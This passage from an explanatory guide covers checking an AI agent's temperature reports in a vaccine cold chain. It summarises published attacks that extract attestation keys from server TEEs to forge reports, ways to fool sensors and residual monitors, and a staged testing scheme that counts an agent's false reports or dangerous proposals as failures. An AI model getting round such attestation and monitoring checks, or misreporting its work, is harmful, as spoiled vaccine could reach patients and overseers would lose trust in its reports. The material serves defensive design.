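The health service would have to manage its loggers' keys for years, starting at the factory, because the guarantee depends on keeping secret both the device's key and the signing key the maker uses to certify it, as Liu and colleagues note. In the SensorGuard-RV prototype, the device's key is part of the chip's configuration. If a maker copied one configuration to every logger, a thief who opened one could forge readings for all of them. Noori and Shepherd say that real devices would need individual keys, which a PUF could supply.

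When a logger arrives, staff should record its public key, its serial number and the probe attached to it. The signature shows which chip signed, but not which probe or box of vaccine the chip was connected to.

A valid signature also doesn't show whether a probe has drifted. Staff need a calibration record for each device, with the date, the reference thermometer and the error at several temperatures. The technician should sign the record, and each reading should include the record's identifier. The sensor should sign the raw reading before any correction is applied, so that staff can revise the correction without invalidating the signature.

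Suppose a logger was accurate in March but reads 0.6 °C too low in June, and may have drifted at any time in between. If the error never exceeded 0.6 °C, any delivery it travelled with since March that has a recorded peak above 7.4 °C may have passed 8 °C, and staff have to examine that delivery again. They can do this only if the stock records show which logger travelled with each delivery. Checking loggers more often shortens the period in doubt.

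Replacing a part can change the key, the calibration or both. If the key is stored in the electronics, replacing only the probe leaves the key unchanged but requires a new calibration record. If the key is inside the probe, the new probe also has a new key, and the verifier will reject its readings until staff register it. Permission to register devices is as sensitive as the keys, since an intruder with that permission could add a false logger.

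When staff retire a worn-out logger, they should erase its key and record the date. Its earlier readings remain good evidence. But if someone has copied the key, they can sign a forged reading with any date, so the logger's signature no longer shows whether a reading is real. An independent record made before the theft, such as a file that a clinic received, can still show that a reading existed by then.

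The health service also has to tell everyone who relies on the signatures when a logger is revoked. A clinic without a network connection might accept readings from a revoked logger for weeks. Certificates that expire after 30 days would limit the delay, but good deliveries would then wait in quarantine if a logger missed its renewal. Revoking a whole model at once, as Nikon did, could leave the clinics short of vaccine, so the health service needs spare loggers of another make and a manual procedure for checking deliveries.

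## Judging how far the trusted hardware can be trusted

Even if a health service manages its keys carefully, someone with physical access to a device can extract a key from it. With field equipment, the party with that access is often the one whose report needs checking. Suppose the vaccine supplier runs an agent in its own warehouse, and the agent signs a report that delivery 17 stayed between 2 and 8 °C until it left. The supplier loses money if the batch turns out to be spoiled, and because it owns the building and the server, it can open the server and try to extract the key.

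Attestation helps against the supplier only if the supplier cannot extract the secret key from its own server. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the protection in current server chips, each using equipment costing less than about $1,000.

### Three attacks on server memory

Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit placed between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail, both led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observe encrypted data on its way to memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects that data. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory. Intel SGX is a TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

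| Attack | Products | Access and time | Equipment | What the attacker can then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Inside the server, under 45 minutes | Under $1,000 | Forge SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Read and change protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Inside the server, about 15 minutes, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Forge Intel attestations; steal keys from programs on AMD servers |

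The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap needs only second-hand electronics. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) contrasts its own costs with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a press account that gives three minutes for TEE.fail, but the difference between the two times hardly matters when the attacker owns the server.

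On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a server that passed as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a statement about any software, on any computer, without running a TEE. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, one forged statement contained nonsense in place of the software hashes and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so work on an unprotected GPU appeared to be protected.

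With such a key, the supplier could run an altered agent, or no agent at all, and still report "4 °C throughout" with the approved hash attached. The clinic's verifier would find nothing wrong.

On AMD, Chuang and colleagues recovered only a signing key that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, not the chip's own attestation key. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that Intel's designs keep the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it. An agent that keeps its own signing key in memory would be exposed on both Intel and AMD servers.

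The attacks exploit the same weakness in how the chips encrypt memory. As long as the key stays the same, identical data at the same address produces identical encrypted data. An observer who recognises the repetitions can work out some of the original data. An older version of SGX for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up that variation to protect up to 1 TB on servers. The encryption circuit is part of the silicon, and Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change it.

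### What the manufacturers promised

Intel and AMD had both excluded this kind of attack from the scope of their protections before anyone carried it out. Intel (2025) cites a 2021 paper in which it said that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when an attacker has physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

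This is a reasonable reply for a large data centre. The Ritual engineer's essay describes Google's sites, which have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring equipment in, attach it to a running server and retrieve the data, probably with help from several people, any of whom could report it. The cloud company also has little to gain from passing off a customer's spoiled vaccine as good.

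A warehouse usually has none of these obstacles. The supplier's technician can open the server on a quiet evening, and the work will look routine in the maintenance record. A driver on a two-day journey has the equipment for almost 200 times as long as the TEE.fail attack takes. A delivery robot may spend the night in a contractor's garage. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, where many applications used TEEs to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine.

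The researchers attacked large servers, which trucks and robots seldom carry, so these results do not show whether a particular logger is easy to break. Many smaller processors with TrustZone do not encrypt their external memory, so someone who can reach that memory has no encryption to defeat.

### Flaws that an update can fix

Operators can fix some flaws in trusted hardware by installing an update. AMD disclosed one such flaw in how its processors checked signatures on microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. The flaw could have let a local administrator load malicious microcode. AMD released an update, and the attestation report shows whether a machine has it, so a verifier can refuse machines that don't.

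Manufacturers also sometimes fix more than they promised. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that requires physical access and that AMD considers outside its threat model. AMD still supplied firmware defences, including for its EPYC chips for embedded equipment.

Other flaws last as long as the chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives a separate attestation key for each firmware version from this secret, so that a break-in on old firmware does not expose the keys of newer versions. Anyone who has the root secret can derive all of these keys and forge a report that claims any firmware version.

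AMD does not think this requires new action. According to AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, the company mitigated the opening stage of the attack in 2021, and the attack is impossible on modern firmware. AMD told Shen and Qin that the theft of the secret depends on that older flaw. But the researchers assume an administrator can reinstall the old firmware, which the chip's permanent boot code does not prevent. AMD's update therefore gives a clinic little protection against a dishonest owner. Guards at the door would not stop a dishonest administrator either, because the attack needs no interposer.

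| Flaw | Who can exploit it | Can an update fix it? | What a verifier can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD microcode signatures | An administrator | Yes | Require the fix in the attestation report |
| AMD firmware flaw disclosed in August 2026 | Someone with physical access | AMD supplies defences | Require the newer firmware |
| Milan root secret | An administrator who can reinstall old firmware | No, because a forged report can claim any version | Refuse this generation of chips |
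| Battering RAM | Someone with physical access | Only in part | Refuse affected servers unless it trusts whoever has custody |
| WireTap and TEE.fail | Someone with physical access | No | Refuse affected servers unless it trusts whoever has custody |

Intel recommends a memory-integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors as extra protection against Battering RAM and other attacks that redirect memory. TEE.fail affects the same generations but only needs to observe memory, so a buyer should not assume that the mode stops it.

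### Chips and enclosures that resist opening

A small signing chip, like those in bank cards and passports, can store the key and sign with it inside one package. The key never passes through external memory, so an interposer on a server's memory cannot reach it. These chips also have shielding and sensors against intrusion, but laboratories have extracted keys from some of them by other methods.

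The chip will still sign whatever the rest of the device sends it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a release candidate, covers interposers, which are devices inserted into the link between a processor and a separate TPM. An attacker could use a similar link inside a logger to send the chip false temperatures to sign. The chip limits this fraud because the attacker cannot copy its key and has to keep control of that particular logger.

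The Ritual engineer's essay also describes research on signing chips that derive their key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), which probing would tend to destroy. The research is expected to take four years, so the health service cannot plan on buying these chips soon.

An enclosure can protect the links between chips as well. In some designs, opening the case trips a switch that erases the key. A dead battery or a hard knock in transit could also erase it, so a good delivery would arrive without a valid signature. A cheaper case that only shows marks when someone opens it works only if someone inspects it.

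### Signed statements of custody

The clinic could instead accept attestations only from machines in the custody of someone it trusts. Ordinary attestation doesn't show who has custody of a machine. When the Ritual engineer wrote the essay, an attestation from a protected virtual machine in Google's cloud did not show that the machine was in a Google building. Someone running a copy of Google's published firmware in a basement could produce an attestation that looked the same.

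Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is meant to close that gap. Each Intel platform has an identifier that appears in its attestation. The owner or a cloud provider signs a statement that the platform with this identifier belongs to a named organisation, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the attestation.

POE is still new. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), which defines its format, is a July 2026 draft labelled as work in progress. The first version of the software, which Benny_Intel announced in the Intel forum post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, could extract identifiers but not yet sign statements. By September 2026, Sakurai described POE as part of the attestation software that Intel ships.

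A custody statement would stop a thief from using a key taken from a second-hand server, because the forged attestations would carry that server's identifier, which nobody trustworthy has endorsed. But it would not stop the supplier from taking a key out of its own endorsed server. Bronk and colleagues warn that a POE is only as trustworthy as its signer, and Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the endorsing organisation's machines.

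The health service therefore gains most if it moves the agent from the warehouse to a guarded data centre whose owner has no stake in the delivery. It can't move the temperature logger there, so the readings would still come from equipment in the supplier's possession.

POE covers only Intel chips. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that ties an attestation to the provider. Sakurai's design lets any organisation endorse Intel, AMD or Arm machines, and it adds about five milliseconds to each check on Intel hardware. The Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

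Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance send people to confirm where a machine is, then vote on adding it to a shared register. Sakurai considers this costly, but an outside witness is more useful than the supplier's signature when the supplier is under suspicion. However, the witness can confirm only where the machine was on the day of the visit.

### Revoking a stolen key

Revoking a stolen key limits the damage only after someone notices the theft. WireTap and TEE.fail can extract a key by observing memory, so the server may keep working normally afterwards.

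The POE format has no built-in way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default. Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. When a server changes hands, they recommend a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identifier that the old statement no longer matches.

A reset does not erase a key that someone has already copied. The thief could keep using the copied key with the old identifier and statement until the statement expires or the verifier stops accepting it. In Sakurai's design, the endorsing organisation publishes its own revocation list, so it does not have to wait for the chip maker.

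### Asking several operators to run the same check

The health service could also have three organisations run the approved agent on the same logger file, each on its own hardware, and accept the batch only if all three agree. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others. A forged acceptance then requires control of all three:

0.05³ = 0.000125, or one chance in 8,000

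But each organisation also has a copy of the data, and an attacker needs to control only one of them to read it:

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or about one chance in seven

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* concludes that adding operators strengthens integrity but weakens secrecy. Cryptographic methods can divide the data so that no single operator holds all of it, but they add delay and network traffic.

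The trade is usually worth making for a temperature record, because a leaked list of temperatures does little harm. The health service should leave patient records out of the shared files and give each operator its own signing key. It also has to accept that any one of the three can block a good delivery by rejecting it.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and three operators using the same model of server are exposed to the same flaws. If the supplier falsifies the logger file before sending it, all three will confirm the same false report.

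### What one stolen key is worth

Whether anyone would attack the hardware depends partly on money. Suppose the supplier saves $8,000 by passing off one spoiled load. The attack equipment costs $1,000, and a specialist charges $20,000 to build it and extract the first key. Suppose also that each further extraction costs $2,000 if every logger or server has its own key. All these figures are invented except the equipment cost, which is roughly that of the TEE.fail attack.

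| Fraud | Cost of the attack | Cost per load | Gain | Result before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One spoiled load | $21,000 | $21,000 | $8,000 | Loss of $13,000 |
| 1,000 loads, one key that works for all | $21,000 | $21 | $8,000,000 | Profit of $7,979,000 |
| 1,000 loads, a different key for each | $2,019,000 | $2,019 | $8,000,000 | Profit of $5,981,000 |

Stealing the key for one load makes no commercial sense, especially when the logger could be put in a $20 cool bag instead. Theft becomes more worthwhile when one key serves many devices, because the attacker pays for it only once. A single supplier might never have 1,000 spoiled loads, but a criminal with a working key could sell forged reports to many suppliers.

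Separate keys raise the cost almost a hundredfold in this example, but the fraud is still profitable. Cost alone would deter it only if each further extraction cost more than about $8,000. A more dependable benefit of separate keys is that revoking one stops the fraud on that device without affecting the others. These costs do not deter someone who wants to harm patients and does not care about profit.

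The health service can also limit how long a stolen key remains useful. Suppose it checks a random share c of deliveries by a physical method that always detects a spoiled load, and revokes the key as soon as it finds one. On average, (1 − c)/c spoiled loads get through before the first is detected. If one key works for all loads and the service checks 10% of them, an average of nine get through. These are worth $72,000 to the attacker, so an attack that costs $21,000 is still profitable. If the service checks 30%, the average falls to 2.3 loads, worth about $19,000, and the attack loses money.

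Penalties reduce the number of checks needed. If discovery also costs the supplier $200,000 in fines and lost contracts, checking 5% of deliveries is enough. An average of 19 loads would get through, worth $152,000, against a total cost of $221,000. This works only if the supplier cannot predict which deliveries the health service will check.

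## Checking signed reports against the physical world

Physical checks would be necessary even if nobody could extract a key. Suppose someone puts the cold store's temperature probe in a cup of crushed ice. The probe signs a reading of 0 °C, which is correct for the ice, and the signature, counter and calibration record are all valid. Because the reading is below the setpoint, the controller leaves the compressor off. Half an hour later, the room has warmed from 5 to 8 °C.

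Cryptography cannot close this gap, so designers have to cover it with a separate assumption. In *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World*, Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which attested sensors recognise people at doors and border crossings. They checked its protocol with an automated prover. Their assumptions include secure hardware that works as specified and, separately, sensors that can detect spoofed readings, so the proof does not cover a sensor that a good mask can fool.

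Screening the agent's plans for dangerous content doesn't help either, because leaving the compressor off is sensible if the room is at 0 °C. Feng and colleagues warn that attacks on sensing can lead to unsafe actions this way without triggering any high-level check.

### A second sensor

If one probe is in the ice and another is on a shelf, their readings soon disagree. The controller can't tell from two probes which is wrong, but with a third it can use the two readings that agree.

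The value of extra probes depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. Suppose each probe gives a dangerously wrong reading on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both probes are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of days, or one day in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each probe's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as a faulty reference thermometer that a technician used to calibrate them. Both are then wrong on

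0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

of days, or about one day in 930. A third probe from the same calibration barely helps, because the shared cause still produces wrong readings on one day in 1,000.

A different kind of sensor shares fewer causes of error with the first. A power meter on the compressor shares no calibration with the probes, and it would show that the compressor had stopped. For deliveries, some vaccine vials carry a label that darkens permanently as it accumulates heat. A driver who keeps the logger in a cool bag while the vials warm up can put a second logger in the same bag, but the labels stay on the vials. The labels do not detect freezing, so the health service needs another check for that.

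### Comparison with a physical model

An operator can also compare a reading with what physics allows. A model predicts the next reading from the last one and the commands since then, and the difference is called the residual:

residual = reading − prediction

Suppose the room cannot cool faster than 0.2 °C a minute. Five minutes after a reading of 5 °C, the lowest possible prediction is 4 °C. The probe in the ice reads 0 °C, so the residual is at least 4 °C in size, and the monitor can raise an alarm.

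If nobody responds, the ice becomes harder to detect, because each new prediction starts from the last reading. With the compressor off, the model predicts a rise of 0.5 °C every five minutes. The reading stays at 0 °C, so each residual is −0.5 °C. A limit of 0.6 °C on single residuals would miss this. The monitor should therefore also track the sum of the residuals, which reaches −6 °C within an hour.

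The limit is a compromise between missed faults and false alarms. If ordinary residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, about 0.27% of them exceed 0.6 °C. With 288 readings a day, a 0.6 °C limit would cause a false alarm on most days, and staff will learn to ignore the alarms. A limit of 0.8 °C cuts false alarms to about one every 55 days but lets larger errors through. Real residuals fit a bell curve less closely, especially when the door is open, so the operator should test a proposed limit on past data and count the alarms.

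This test detects sudden changes better than constant errors. A probe that always reads 2 °C too low produces small residuals, because the prediction starts from the same wrong reading. Someone who knows the model can also defeat the test by enclosing the probe in a small heated box and making the box's temperature follow the prediction.

### Random changes to the controls

A recording of normal readings, such as the one Stuxnet replayed, can also pass a residual test. In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect such recordings, now called physical watermarking. The operator adds small random changes to the commands and checks that their effects appear in the readings. An old recording fails this check because it contains the effects of earlier changes instead of the new ones.

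In the cold store, a separate device could toss a coin every hour to decide whether to raise or lower the setpoint by 0.3 °C. It would then subtract the temperature expected without the change from the reported temperature, and reverse the sign of the difference whenever it had lowered the setpoint. If the readings come from the room as it is now, these differences average about 0.3 °C. If they come from a recording or a sensor placed in a cup of ice, the average is about zero.

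Other disturbances add noise to the result. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C each hour, its average over N hours has a standard deviation of 0.3/√N °C. After 36 hours this is 0.05 °C, so a limit of 0.15 °C lies three standard deviations from both expected values. Changes of 0.6 °C would give the same certainty in 9 hours but would cause larger temperature swings in the room.

*Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) judges a watermark by how often it detects replays and how much it reduces control performance. For plants that lack an accurate model from which to design a watermark, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, developed an algorithm that learns how the plant responds while it runs. They proved that the resulting watermark converges to the best compromise between detection and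 control performance.

Even 9 hours is far too slow to save vaccine in the cup-of-ice case. Watermarking suits deceptions that last for days, or equipment that responds in seconds. It also fails if the attacker can see the random changes and calculate the right response. Stuxnet ran on the controllers that carried out the commands, so it could have done this. An agent that both chose the random changes and reported their effects would provide no independent evidence.

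### Magnets on lorry gearboxes

The EU requires heavy lorries to carry a tachograph, which records driving time, rest and speed so that drivers cannot hide long hours. New vehicles have had digital tachographs since May 2006. A motion sensor on the gearbox sends signals to a recorder in the cab. According to the Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Digital tachographs*, the two are paired and exchange encrypted signals, and the recorder logs attempts to tamper with the cable between them.

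Drivers defeated this with magnets. Such sensors typically detect the teeth of a turning gear magnetically, and a strong magnet nearby can keep them from doing so. Commercial Motor reported that magistrates in Rochdale, England, fined a driver £200 for putting a magnet on his gearbox sensor, which made the tachograph show him at rest. The encryption protected the data sent from the sensor to the recorder, but the magnet interfered with the measurement before any data was sent.

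The EU responded with the smart tachograph, which also has a satellite receiver and compares the two speeds. Borio, Cano and Baldini tested the comparison for the EU's Joint Research Centre in *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph* (2018). It is a residual test with the satellite speed as the prediction:

1. Every 10 seconds, the recorder calculates the difference between the two speeds, ignoring its sign.
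2. It collects the 30 differences from the past five minutes and discards the largest six.
3. It averages the remaining 24 and records a "motion conflict" if the average exceeds 10 km/h.

If a magnet makes a lorry appear parked while it drives at 80 km/h, each difference is 80 km/h. After ten such differences, the average is (10 − 6) × 80/24 ≈ 13 km/h, so the test would detect the fraud in about 100 seconds.

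Discarding the largest differences prevents brief faults from causing alarms. In one motorway tunnel, the receiver lost its signal for 28 seconds. It repeated its last speed for 10 seconds and then reported zero, but the average hardly changed. The tests produced no false alarms in more than ten hours of driving, though they were done in cars and did not include dense city traffic. When the researchers artificially lengthened the outage, the average began to rise after about a minute. A long tunnel could look like fraud unless the recorder also logs the missing signal.

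Small falsifications can also pass the test. On the motorway, at an average of 110 km/h, someone could scale one speed by almost 10% before reaching the test's limit. The health service has to allow for such undetected errors in its safety margins. The cold store's monitor switched on the backup cooling at 6.7 °C, which allowed for a probe error of 0.3 °C. If the only check on that probe is a comparison that allows a difference of 1 °C, the switching point has to fall to 8.0 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 6.0 °C.

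A driver can still defeat the comparison by falsifying both speeds at once. The driver could put a magnet on the gearbox and, on the road, rebroadcast satellite signals recorded in a lorry park, so that both sensors show a parked vehicle. The EU's 2016 regulation, which EU Monitor reproduces, provides for smart tachographs to transmit data to roadside control officers. An officer who receives "at rest" from a passing lorry knows that the record is false.

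An operator can check an agent's report against a power meter in the same way, as long as the agent cannot write to the meter.

### Signed satellite messages

Signatures on the satellites' messages make part of this fraud harder. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has used them operationally since 24 July 2025, according to *From Testing to Operations* by EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency. EUSPA says version 2 smart tachographs must use these signatures and calls the resulting navigation data "tamper-proof".

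That description is too strong for positions. A receiver calculates its position from messages stating where each satellite is and from the time each signal takes to arrive, but the signature covers only the messages. Someone who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay can change the apparent distances while every signature remains valid, though a receiver with its own good clock may notice a long delay.

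The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) states that the service authenticates the satellites' data but not the distances a receiver measures to them, does not by itself guarantee a true position, and is only for uses that do not affect the safety of human life. Galileo plans further services that will also authenticate the signals. EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* adds that the current service will later cover data from the American GPS satellites.

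The health service could use signed messages to support a report of a van's route. But even a perfectly accurate position only shows where the receiver is, and the vaccine may be in another van.

### Cameras in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to check reports from governments that control the sites it monitors. Its newer cameras have tamper-indicating cases and batteries that last for long periods without outside power. Three layers of cryptography protect the images. A core that reacts to tampering contains both the keys and the optical sensor, which makes it difficult to feed the signing electronics a false picture, although someone could still hold a photograph in front of the lens.

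Seals can reveal some of what a camera misses, such as someone opening a container outside its view. Each of the IAEA's metal seals has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces. The agency records both before issuing the seal, so a forger who copies only the number will fail. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* explains that experts examine the metal seals after inspectors return them. Inspectors can check fibre-optic seals on site by comparing a new image of each seal's pattern with an earlier one. Checking seals takes a lot of work. According to the IAEA, inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. The agency regularly sends a core group of about 275 inspectors into the field.

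A chapter from ESARDA (2021), the European association for safeguards research, interprets the agency's rules as giving seals and cameras a supporting role. These devices register anomalies while inspectors are away, and someone must then check whether any material is missing. The health service could likewise treat a broken seal or a strange reading as a reason to examine the vaccine, without assuming it has spoiled.

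When the party under inspection stops cooperating, as Iran did, recordings can be lost, and no signature can restore them. From February 2021, the agency's additional cameras there kept running, but their recordings stayed in Iran under seal. After an incident at a centrifuge workshop that June, inspectors found one camera destroyed and its storage unit missing (BNN Bloomberg, 2021).

In June 2022 Iran had the additional cameras removed. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that the agency could tolerate an interruption of at most three to four weeks before needing much stricter measures. The cameras were not reinstalled in time, and the IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never restore "continuity of knowledge", or an unbroken account of Iran's centrifuges and some of its materials. Egypt Independent's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026)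 reports that the agency's board voted in September 2026 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council.

The loss of the storage unit is a reason to send each signed reading to another organisation immediately, instead of leaving the only copy with the party under inspection. The health service also has to decide in advance how long a gap it will accept, which depends on how quickly the goods can spoil. If vaccine at 5 °C closes about 63% of the gap to its surroundings in 60 minutes, as in the earlier example, and someone leaves it in air at 35 °C, it reaches 8 °C after

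60 × ln(30/27) = 6.3 minutes

A logger that records every five minutes leaves a ten-minute gap if it misses one reading. Later readings of 5 °C cannot show what happened during the gap, so staff should quarantine the box until they have checked it some other way.

### Tying a record to a box of medicine

A complete and accurate temperature record is useless if it belongs to another box. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to trace each package of prescription medicine electronically. According to the consultancy Freyr Solutions, each package carries a square barcode with a product number, serial number, lot number and expiry date. Companies exchange these details electronically whenever they pass a package on.

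The tracing requirements took effect on 27 November 2023, but small pharmacies are still exempt from the electronic part. On 6 August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended their exemption to 27 November 2027, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. The FDA counts a pharmacy as small if its owner employs at most 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians. These pharmacies must still buy from authorised partners and investigate suspect products, according to the National Community Pharmacists Association's *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026).

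Checking a package's serial number can expose a counterfeit, but it is less effective when the counterfeiter has copied a genuine number, because both packages will scan as valid. Someone has to compare the two scans to find the duplicate. The barcode also doesn't record temperature, so a genuine package that was left in the sun can still scan as valid.

To link the temperature readings to the packages, the supplier can put the logger inside the box, close the box with a numbered seal, and sign one record that lists the packages' serial numbers, the seal and the logger. The clinic checks all three on arrival. A driver can no longer move the logger to a cool bag without breaking the seal. But the method fails if the supplier's staff pack vaccine that is already spoiled, or if the clinic accepts a seal without comparing its number.

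Companies sometimes propose a shared ledger for such records. Each company keeps a copy, and each entry includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without the others being able to detect it. This helps to find duplicate serial numbers and shows who entered what. But if the supplier enters "4 °C throughout" for a vaccine batch that reached 25 °C, every company will hold the same false entry. Comparing the copies cannot reveal the error, though someone who has examined the vaccine can add a correction.

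### How many pallets to inspect

Someone therefore has to examine some of the goods without warning. Suppose a supplier's agent reports that 1,000 pallets are good, and 20 of them are bad. If inspectors choose n pallets at random, the chance that they miss every bad one is

(980/1000) × (979/999) × … × ((981 − n)/(1001 − n))

With n = 138, this comes to just under 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad pallet. The number they need depends heavily on how many are bad:

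| Bad pallets among 1,000 | Pallets to inspect for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 57 |
| 20 | 138 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 1 | 950 |

If the inspectors find nothing wrong with 138 pallets, they have good evidence that there are fewer than 20 bad ones, but little evidence that there are none. Sampling can therefore catch a supplier that cheats on a large scale, but it cannot certify each dose.

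The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognise a bad pallet. If they recognise only half of the bad pallets they inspect, they need to inspect about twice as many pallets. A thermometer reading on arrival is a weak test because it can miss earlier warming, which only heat-sensitive labels or laboratory tests of potency can reveal.

The health service can keep the choice unpredictable by requiring a signed report on all 1,000 pallets before it draws the random numbers. The supplier then cannot change its claims to suit the sample. If 20 pallets are bad, a sample of 138 contains 2.8 of them on average. Finding a single bad pallet is therefore a reason to quarantine the whole consignment, since removing only that pallet would probably leave many other bad ones.

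## Gathering test evidence before the agent acts alone

When inspectors find no bad pallets in a sample, they can put an upper limit on how many the consignment is likely to contain. The health service can limit its estimate of the agent's error rate in the same way if the agent passes every test, provided the tests resemble the work. It needs this evidence before it lets the agent accept deliveries and set the cooling without approval, and it has to collect the evidence without spoiling vaccine. It can start with tests in which mistakes do no harm and let the agent handle real stock only after good results.

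### From recordings to live work

The easiest test uses recorded data. Staff give the agent the logger files and paperwork from past deliveries, then compare its decisions with the results of later vaccine examinations. This works for decisions about accepting deliveries, because the agent's answer does not change the recorded data. It is less useful for testing control of the cooling, because if the agent chooses 4 °C for a day when the old controller held 6 °C, staff cannot tell from the recording how the room would have responded.

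In a simulation, the room does respond to the agent's commands. Testers can also create events that would be rare or ruinous in a real store, such as a sensor that sticks during a heatwave. Feng and colleagues call for interactive tests of this kind, and suggest injecting faults and recording how often the fallback succeeds and how long it takes. But the results depend on how well the simulator matches the real room. An agent that does well in a simulated room that responds in five minutes may overcorrect in a real one that takes thirty.

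In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers can then connect the real controller, thermostat and network to the simulated room. A computer sends the controller the electrical signals that a probe would produce and reads the commands meant for the compressor. The test can expose a wrong unit, a slow network or a miswired interlock without putting any vaccine at risk.

*What A Mirror Reveals About Testing Robots* (Or, 2026) argues that acceptance testing for industrial robots should start by asking what the machine does when the model is wrong. In the cold store, engineers can find out by disconnecting the agent and sending bad commands themselves: a setpoint of −2 °C, six changes in a minute, or nothing for an hour. The thermostat and the backup cooling have to respond correctly every time.

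AI can also help to prepare the tests. In *Before The Robot Arrives*, Saifoulline (2026) argues that a useful factory agent helps engineers discover what could go wrong before they install a machine, but does not approve the automation. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports that reliability testing of industrial agents was a theme of a Beijing conference in early December.

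The next stage is shadow running, in which the agent receives live readings and deliveries and records what it would do, while staff and the old controller do the work. This can reveal things the simulator left out, such as a supplier whose loggers record in Fahrenheit. Staff make mistakes too, so someone has to settle each disagreement between them and the agent by examining the vaccine.

When the agent starts acting with human approval, its commands affect the real room. A dangerous proposal counts as a failure even if a person refuses it. The people who review proposals need testing too, so a supervisor can plant a few bad ones and see whether anyone stops them.

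Finally, the agent acts alone within narrow limits. It might choose setpoints between 4 and 6 °C and accept deliveries from one supplier, but only on weekdays when staff are in the building.

The operator should set the pass marks before it sees any results. The ones below are invented for the cold store.

| Stage | The agent moves on when | The agent goes back when |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | It rejects all of 150 spoiled loads and at most 2% of good ones | It accepts a spoiled load |
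| Simulation | The room stays between 2 and 8 °C for a simulated year that includes every listed fault | The room leaves that range, or the simulator stops matching the real room |
| Real controllers, simulated room | The limits hold against 500 deliberately bad commands | A limit acts late or not at all |
| Shadow running | Three months pass, including hot weather, without an unsafe decision | It would have accepted a load that proved to be spoiled |
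| Acting with approval | Staff find nothing dangerous in 1,000 proposals and catch every planted error | It makes a dangerous proposal, or staff approve a planted one |
| Alone within narrow limits | A year passes without a wrong acceptance; the operator then widens one limit | The backup takes over twice in a month, or the agent makes a false report |

An agent that fails should return to the earliest stage that could have revealed the fault. If it misread a Fahrenheit file during shadow running, the testers should add such files to the recorded data and restart testing with that data.

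### The rule of three

Suppose the agent wrongly accepts a fraction p of all deliveries, and each delivery is independent of the others. The chance of n deliveries without a wrong acceptance is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

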